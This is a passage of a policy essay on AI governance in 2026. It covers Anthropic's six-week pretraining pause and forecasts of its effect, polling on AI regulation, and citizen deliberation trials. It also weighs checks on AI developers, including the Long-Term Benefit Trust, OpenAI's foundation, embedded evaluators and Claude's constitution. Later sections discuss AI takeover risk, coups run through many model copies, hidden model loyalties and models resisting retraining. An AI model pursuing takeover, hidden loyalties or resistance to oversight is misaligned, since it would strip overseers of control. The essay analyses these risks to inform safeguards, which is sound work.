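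The four layers also don't slow anyone down. Parekh recounts that when Amodei called for pacing the frontier in mid-September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, while Huang had spoken against slowing down two days before the call. The accord that all of their companies could sign just over two weeks later covered checking models and left each company to choose its own speed.

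People close to the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but Anthropic had promised to admit them before the accord existed. Two months is too short to judge whether the other companies will keep their word. A voluntary promise can work while it is easy to keep and the president is paying attention, but the accord hasn't yet been tested under harder conditions.

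### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice on its own in November. Amodei, who had been calling for slower progress since September, announced on the 30th that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and Lotz reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

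He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland reports that in the group's modelling the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

The forecasters used their model of AI takeoff, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. In the simulation, they delayed the pretraining run by six weeks but let the company's other research continue. Researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the training run benefits from what they find during the delay.

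A simplified calculation shows how a six-week pause can set research back by only a few days. If the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days would lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The 6 per cent is invented to fit the forecasters' result, and their simulation is much more complex, but the same reasoning explains why the date of one training run matters so little. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the same pause would lose the full 42 days.

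Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Forecasters think this repeated wait would matter more than the single pause if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. The table compares their estimates for several measures.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
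|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
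| A 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that independent auditors verify how each company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean think even a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more lasting. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. As with the pause, research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

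All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The group's forecasts have also shifted a lot. In August its most bullish member gave even odds that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027. The model is too imprecise to support an estimate as exact as 2 to 3 days, although a model can be wrong about the date of an event and still be roughly right about how far a pause would move it.

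Counting the days of delay also leaves out most of what Anthropic said the pause was for. If the company used those weeks to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Anthropic's staffing changes could matter more than the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

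Some readers doubted the pause was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

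Investors didn't object, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that shareholders reward caution, because weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have raised the price. A six-week delay may also be too short to cost shareholders much, so a two-year pause would be a much better test of their patience.

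On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reports. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics wanted more caution, so they may have made the delay more likely, though Amodei described it as the company's own initiative.

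### Comparing the cases

The table lists what each group had and what it lacked when it mattered. SB 1047 and SB 53 have separate rows because they ended differently.

| Case | Main source of strength | What it lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Legal power to dismiss Altman | Staff and investors | Altman returned within five days |
| SB 1047 | The legislature and favourable polls | The governor's signature | Veto |
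| SB 53 | The legislature, the governor and Anthropic | Strong penalties and any power to stop a model | Became law |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Control of its own model, and other customers | The government's tolerance | Kept its bans, lost the Pentagon's business |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | Legal force | Too early to judge |
| Training delay | Control of its own training | Power over rivals | Small delay, with safety benefits unknown |

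Public opposition does not clearly explain any of these failures. OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft had the money to hire them. Wiener's first bill had public approval, at least in the polls its supporters cited, but one man, the governor, vetoed it. Anthropic's refusal ran into the state's legal power. More public support might have helped in the last two cases, but only by changing the mind of an official with the authority to say no.

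That may understate the importance of public opinion. Voters elected both Newsom and Trump, and an electorate that cared strongly about AI safety might have chosen different officials or frightened the ones it had. The accord and SB 53 exist partly because politicians wanted to be seen doing something about AI. But public support works slowly, through elections, so it would have been of little use to OpenAI's board, which needed allies by Monday morning.

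Cautious measures also seem to have survived more easily when powerful people had little to lose from them. The companies could accept SB 53's reporting rules and the accord's promises, and Anthropic's investors could accept a six-week delay. By contrast, Altman's dismissal threatened his employees' shares, and SB 1047 threatened developers with lawsuits. Anthropic's two bans are a partial exception, since the company kept them at real cost, though it could afford to.

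These five episodes can only suggest a pattern, because a handful of chosen cases can't establish a rule. Even if all five had failed outright, cautious groups could still have a fairly good chance of success. If such groups succeeded 40 per cent of the time, five independent attempts would all fail about 8 per cent of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). The episodes also aren't independent, since all of them took place in the United States within about three years and Anthropic had some part in four of them.

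These episodes are also the ones that made the news, and open fights get more coverage than quiet agreement. When an executive privately talks colleagues out of a dangerous release, there is no court ruling to document it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which seems to have given defenders some extra months, isn't on the list and would make the record look better, though it would look worse if it also counted any cautious employee who gave up and left without telling anybody.

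Better evidence would come from comparing groups that had similar legal power, money and staff but different amounts of public support. Wiener's two bills come closest, since both went to the same governor, but the second also required much less of the companies.

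## What the public wants from AI policy and how well it can decide

In all the main polls of 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and under more regulation. The polls are less useful for judging how much people care or what they would give up to get these changes. Trials in which citizens study the subject before answering test public judgement better, though AI companies have run several of the best-known ones.

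### What most Americans say

AP-NORC, a polling centre shared by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the "too quickly" share at 63 per cent. Pew allowed people to say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did. AP-NORC had hardly any undecided answers, and more of its respondents called the pace about right (27 per cent to Pew's 19). People without a firm view may therefore lean towards "about right" when a pollster presses them, though opinion may also have changed in the seven months between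 the polls.

Most Americans also want the government to act. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin doesn't give the sample, the dates or the exact wording. If the poll asked about both kinds of pause in one question, people who opposed a data centre near them but didn't mind new models had no way to say so.

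Other pollsters found similar majorities. In early October, Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even among frequent users of AI, 62 per cent wanted more. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, 68 per cent supported a formal government review of advanced models before release, as did 64 per cent of Republicans, the Star-Telegram reported.

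The public is therefore more cautious than the developers, including Anthropic, the most careful of them. Anthropic's six-week training delay is far less than the pause that 63 per cent say they want. The gap between the public and OpenAI looks wider. Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it.

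### Experts and other countries

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. It found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of the public, worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

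The experts might be optimistic because of what they know, or because optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI. Either way, the survey gives little evidence that people would want fewer rules if they understood the technology.

Pew also surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was among the highest in the United States, at 50 per cent, and was only 16 per cent in South Korea. In a larger online survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Many more people thus want rules for AI than are mainly worried about it. People in a country where excitement about AI is common might still reject a pause that worried Americans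 had chosen.

### Where Americans divide

Most Republicans (54 per cent) and Democrats (76 per cent) told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The parties differ more over what AI policy is for. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, the main reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

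Many people seem to think AI is worse for the country than for themselves. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 per cent called it bad for society, but people split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. A third saw a high risk of human extinction from AI (40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans), while 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A policy aimed only at the gravest dangers would therefore miss much of what worries people.

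The public agrees even less about who should be in charge. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### What polls leave out

People can answer a poll question about AI without having given the subject much thought. One way to measure how much they care is to see whether they pick AI over other issues. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 per cent included AI and 61 per cent included inflation and the cost of living. AI's share had tripled since December 2025, so its importance to the public is rising fast from a low level.

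*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another poll, in which voters of both parties said that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The same 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. Alex Bores, a New York politician and a leading target of the AI industry's campaign spending, founded the new organisation that commissioned the poll. The low ranking is somewhat more credible than the result on public control, because only the latter suited the sponsor.

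Pollsters also seldom ask people what they would give up for the policies they want. Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they would see the slowdown as a benefit. Pollsters could ask a harder question by naming something people want, such as a new cancer treatment, that the standards would delay by two years.

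Public opinion can shift a lot when people are told a specific cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide bans on data centres softens when companies promise to cover the electricity costs. This suggests that part of the opposition to AI is about household bills and might disappear if somebody else paid them.

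Poll results also depend on wording, especially the alternative a question offers. The table compares the Wall Street Journal's result with three others: a Future of Life Institute survey listed by the campaign group Public Citizen, a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), and a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

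| Poll | What people considered | Who answered | Share choosing caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | A pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards | Americans | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Adults | 64% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Registered voters | About 80% |
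| CNBC, October 2026 | A pause, or continued development while Congress works on rules | Trump's MAGA supporters | 27% |

The drop in the last row is partly due to whom CNBC was asking about. But the question also offered a middle option, which 55 per cent chose. The wider public might do the same, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The polls show firm support for slowing down and much less certain support for a halt.

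Polls on data centres vary even more. Gallup results from May 2026 showed 70 per cent of Americans opposed to one in their community. In June, 34 per cent were opposed and 38 per cent in favour, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The gap is many times bigger than a normal margin of error, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in the weeks between the polls. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, which tested messages earlier, found that a call to build data centres while protecting consumers did 40 points better than a call to slow or stop construction, though both criticised the industry.

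Even so, the share of people who think AI is moving too fast has stayed near two thirds across several polling organisations and question wordings, so pollsters can't always produce whatever answer they like. People can also start worrying about a new risk without worrying less about others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

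### The November 2026 midterms

AI probably decided few votes in the American midterm elections, although candidates talked about it more than ever. A month earlier, four in five people had left it out of their top five issues. Those who did care had no obvious party to reward, because almost equal numbers of people trusted each party more on AI. The day before the vote, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) described a distrust of big technology companies among both parties' voters. That shared distrust wouldn't help voters choose between the parties unless the candidates disagreed on the issue.

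An issue that decides few people's votes may have little effect on an election. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3 per cent of voters choose their candidate on AI alone and split 60 to 40 for the more cautious one. Compared with an even split, this adds 0.6 percentage points to that candidate's margin (3 per cent times 0.2), which would decide only a very close race.

Data centres are the most likely exception, because they are local and visible, and they had become prominent in several major races. In Boudreau's (2026) survey, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, opposition to building one nearby rose from 32 to 58 per cent between December and September. But people who vote against a data centre aren't necessarily voting for safer models. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that local opposition rose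 12 points while broader views of AI hardly changed.

The industry can also outspend its critics. Bores lost his race for Congress, but that one loss had many possible causes and doesn't prove that industry spending caused his defeat. Politicians may still respond to rising concern before it decides an election, because they don't want to wait until 2028 to learn how much it has grown.

### Whether citizens can judge

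A sceptic could accept these figures but object that people who know little about AI shouldn't set AI policy. An ordinary poll can't answer this objection because it mostly records what people think before they have looked into the subject. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to find out what they think afterwards. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts. They then take the same survey again, and the organisers compare their answers with those of people who didn't take part.

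A mathematical argument also supports trusting groups of ordinary people. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With 101 people who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is less reliable than any one of them, and with 101 people who are each right 45 per cent of the time, it is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

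People who have all read the same slanted briefing don't judge independently either, and adding more of them won't correct the error. So the result depends a great deal on who writes the briefing and chooses the questions. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it doesn't help the patients and parents in the earlier example judge how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of a new model.

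Anthropic's 2023 consultation, which Lovely criticised, tested whether the public could write rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on possible rules and propose their own. They added 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions and turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

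About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models did equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

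Also in 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in each country thought chatbots should be able to use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as the person knew about it. They took a similar view of chatbots that behave like humans. Accepting the technology on a condition is a fairly sensible way to handle both questions.

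In 2025, OpenAI tried something narrower, which it called collective alignment. It asked just over 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible chatbot answers to contentious requests and explain their choices. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes, postponed others and rejected some.

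Taiwan's government gave citizens more influence. In 2024 its digital ministry, under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 people to ask about online scams, many of which used AI to fake celebrities' faces. The ministry then chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they discussed remedies in small online groups. They favoured making platforms verify their advertisers and pay for losses if they didn't. A few months later, parliament passed a law with similar requirements. Tang discusses such methods with Frazier (2026) in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

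| Trial | Who chose the subject | Who decided what to do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner, though participants could add statements | Anthropic |
| Meta, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Meta |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Taiwan, 2024 | The digital ministry | The elected parliament |

The results weren't binding in any of the four cases. Taiwan came closest, because participants could see whether their representatives followed their advice and vote against those who didn't.

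These trials are good evidence against the claim that ordinary people can't reason about AI at all, but weaker evidence about how well they would make the decisions that a competent minority most wants to make alone. No trial had participants decide whether to train a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, or whether to slow down while a rival country speeds up. Citizens can't easily estimate that chance, even after a weekend of briefings. But specialists could give an assembly their estimates and explain where they disagree, then ask how large a risk the benefits would justify. That would be a harder test than any of the four trials, and a company that wanted public consent could offer to fund it without controlling it.

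### Austin's standard

Mackenzie Austin proposes that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Anthropic's experiment was fairly representative, since the participants were a rough cross-section of US adults, and fairly transparent, since Anthropic published the constitution they wrote and explained its methods. It did badly on accountability because the participants could do nothing if the company ignored them.

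Austin criticizes two more recent arrangements. The first is the White House accord of September 2026, which came out of a private meeting between officials and executives. The second is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that FINRA works only because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer.

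This criticism is persuasive, but Austin relies too heavily on polls. She treats the 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll as the will of the people, which officials have replaced with their own preferences. But officials can't work out which safety standards to adopt from support for standards in general, and an elected government may sometimes have good reasons to resist a majority. Her three requirements can also conflict. For example, publishing the results of a test for biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon, so a body might have to be less transparent with the public and answer to a legislative committee instead.

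Several places are experimenting with more representative methods. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists a civic assembly in Snohomish, panels in Utah and a state programme called Engaged California. Researchers behind Stanford's deliberation platform argue in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* that voluntary experiments aren't enough and that public input needs a regular place in decisions about technology. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* criticises exercises that collect people's views but leave the organisers in complete control of the outcome, which it calls "participation-washing".

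Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may currently be best able to organise a worldwide deliberation. It grants that the result would have limited legitimacy, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison leaves out that those constitutions created courts and legislatures through which people could demand the correction. A company's consultation gives people no such means unless the company gives up some control.

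### Whether a cautious public would back a cautious few

The polls suggest that the public would favour caution about how fast AI is developed. People who want a competent minority to decide often fear that the public would choose badly, but that minority also claims to favour caution. It might therefore win public consent more easily than it expects, at least for measures that slow development or require testing.

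Many people are also willing to give experts a role in regulating AI, but there is little support for leaving it to AI companies. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 per cent included independent experts from outside both government and the industry, more than chose any other option. A third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Only 21 per cent chose AI companies, and 17 per cent trusted none of the options.

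A careful company would have particular trouble winning public support if its plan was to stay ahead. It would need more data centres, which most Americans say they don't want nearby, and the public would have to accept faster development now in exchange for a promise to slow down later. An agency with the power to block dangerous models, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would require much less public trust.

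Some of this goodwill might not last. People who support caution because they fear for their jobs may want rules that safety researchers consider a distraction, and they could change their minds if AI made them richer. A favourable poll also isn't public consent, because the respondents haven't authorised any representative to act on their answers. But while opinion is on its side, the minority could seek that authority through a law that names the regulator, limits its powers and lets voters remove the people who appointed it.

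## Whether a small group can be held to account

A law that names a regulator and limits its powers would be one kind of check on a competent minority. Several other kinds already exist, though AI companies designed most of them for themselves. A good enough check could answer both objections while leaving the technical work to the specialists. If the people who operate it answer to the public, the minority acts with some authority. The check must also work without the minority's agreement, so that the minority no longer has the unchecked power that Pettit calls domination.

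To judge whether a check on a small group is real, it helps to ask who appoints the checkers, what they can see, whether they can stop a decision, and whether the group can remove them. A check that the group can cancel may still do some good, but only while the group wants it to.

### When a democracy may hand over power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, spent years exercising power that no voter had given him. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he sets out when a democracy may give decisions to officials whom politicians can't overrule from day to day. His main conditions are roughly these:

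- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the officials are meeting it.
- The public broadly agrees on the goal, and its preferences are fairly stable.
- Elected politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves.
- There is good reason to expect the officials' tools to work, and there are enough experts outside the agency to judge what it does.
- The officials don't have to make big choices about society's values, or about who gains and who loses.
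- The legislature is able to oversee them.

Setting interest rates comes close to passing the test. Most people want low inflation, anyone can look up the inflation rate, and politicians facing an election are tempted to cut rates too soon.

Keeping AI from helping terrorists make a virus would meet some of the conditions too, because nearly everyone shares the goal. It does worse on the condition about tools, because tests for AI risks are still crude, and on the one about outside experts, because so many specialists work for frontier developers. Deciding how large a risk of catastrophe to accept fails outright, because that is a choice about values, as the example of the patients and the parents showed. So on Tucker's account, an agency could enforce a limit on risk that the legislature set, but it couldn't choose the limit.

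Tucker also wants the law to settle in advance what happens in an emergency, so that unelected officials don't invent new powers during one. No frontier developer meets his conditions, however careful it is, because none has a mandate from a legislature.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

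The trustees of Anthropic's trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so nobody outside the trust chooses them (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). In October 2026, they were Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the heads of a global health organisation and a national-security think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

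The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and the company must notify the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Outsiders see much less, and in early October Anthropic had still not published the agreement that governs the trust, though loops argued that it should.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. It can do this mainly through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

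An empty seat can therefore remove the trust's majority on the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by early October. For about five months, the board had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive and one of the people the trust's directors are supposed to check, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

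Another weakness of the trust is that others can cancel it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that, before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. The S-1 gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Requiring the employees' support offers some protection, but employees may side with a company's leaders, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they backed their chief executive against the board.

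Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks that a way to dismiss the trustees is a strength. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) warns of the opposite danger, that self-appointed individuals decide how much of other people's profit to sacrifice. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it couldn't easily remove. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Seven American states sold Unilever holdings, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, though the dispute probably doesn't explain all of that loss. Unilever then overrode the directors, gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, and later got rid of its ice cream business.

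Fried expects trustees who can lose their positions to push a little and then back off. That may reassure investors, but it also means the trust will probably be weakest in the kind of dispute it exists for, when safety would cost a great deal of money.

A trustee who hopes for a job at the company would also have a reason to be lenient with it. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company as a trustee.

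One check on Anthropic has weakened another. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules excuse Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI kept a nonprofit in charge when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety. On paper, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of the board and has no veto.

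But nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sits on the company's board, so in a dispute most of them would have to overrule themselves. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board. When the structure began, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee, joined only the foundation's board, as a deliberate exception to the overlap.

OpenAI must deal with outsiders to change these terms, because it agreed them with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They have legal powers over charities, and voters can remove them. This gives OpenAI a better safeguard against cancellation than Anthropic has, though Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement to help its own flotation. In an abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA calls the design the most elaborate of its kind among frontier developers,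 but argues that it creates friction over the wrong things.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Karpf doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent of it. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator with the same skills and data but a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for one. Matching that pay would take rich funders, who he thinks would have large investments in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

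METR has since behaved better than the comparison would lead us to expect. In November 2026 it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator that had lost its independence would probably not have published that. But METR could not have stopped a training run, and Anthropic could still have ended METR's access.

Most of these problems have ordinary remedies. A public agency could pay evaluators out of a levy on all frontier developers, so that no company would decide how much its own inspectors earned. American law already bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave, and Congress could extend the rule to AI, though this would deter some good applicants. Congress could also require developers to give inspectors access. A careful company can't do most of this by itself,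 since it can take back a promise to submit to inspection.

### Models that refuse to help

A coup that relied on AI workers would fail if they refused to take part. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that is meant to make it refuse. Under it, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and should refuse illegitimate requests for power even from Anthropic. The document compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier usurpers needed.

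It gives Claude three tests of legitimacy. The process test asks whether someone gains power by methods widely accepted as fair, such as winning an election, or by fraud, coercion or getting around constitutional limits. The accountability test asks whether courts, elections or a free press could still check that power afterwards. The transparency test asks whether the person is acting openly, because concealment is often a sign of an unfair process.

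Helping a president write campaign speeches passes the tests of process, transparency and accountability, while helping the president secretly plan to cancel the election fails all three. Claude's choice is harder if a frightened legislature votes, openly and lawfully, to give the president emergency powers for a year. The vote passes on process and transparency, but nobody can judge accountability until they see whether the president gives up the powers when the year ends.

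A model may also lack the information to recognize what it is helping with. A plotter could divide a coup into thousands of ordinary tasks and give each to a separate copy. Unlike soldiers in a barracks, the copies might have no way to tell each other what they were asked to do.

The constitution is limited as a check on Anthropic because Anthropic both writes the rules and trains the model to follow them. Anyone can read the text, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a model inside the company obeys it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but not necessarily its specialized ones. Anthropic can also train a model to drop a rule, and under the constitution Claude should not resist legitimate retraining or shutdown. There is a good reason for this, since a model that fought its makers could be the start of a loss of control.

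A model cannot act as a check on the few people who are able to retrain it, but a model that nobody can retrain is dangerous. This conflict would be less severe if no small group could retrain the model alone. For example, the law could require an outside body to approve any change to a model's rules on seizing power, and let auditors look for versions that lack those rules.

### Sharing access and ownership

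Forethought's coup report recommends such audits, which would also search models for hidden loyalties. An auditor would need to see the weights, the training data and the records of how staff use the model, far more than companies now show most outsiders. The report also recommends that companies share their most capable systems with several independent groups. A legislature with a model as good as the company's could find flaws in what the company told it, though sharing wouldn't directly stop a decision. Unless a law required the sharing, a company could withdraw access when it became inconvenient. A government could also cut off access, as the export controls of June 2026 showed.

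Researchers at Forethought have suggested a multinational AGI project to keep any one government from having that power. Their model is Intelsat, the consortium that 11 countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investments. The United States began with 61 per cent, and an important decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. The United States could therefore block any important decision, but to pass one it needed about a third of the other members' votes (12.5 out of 39).

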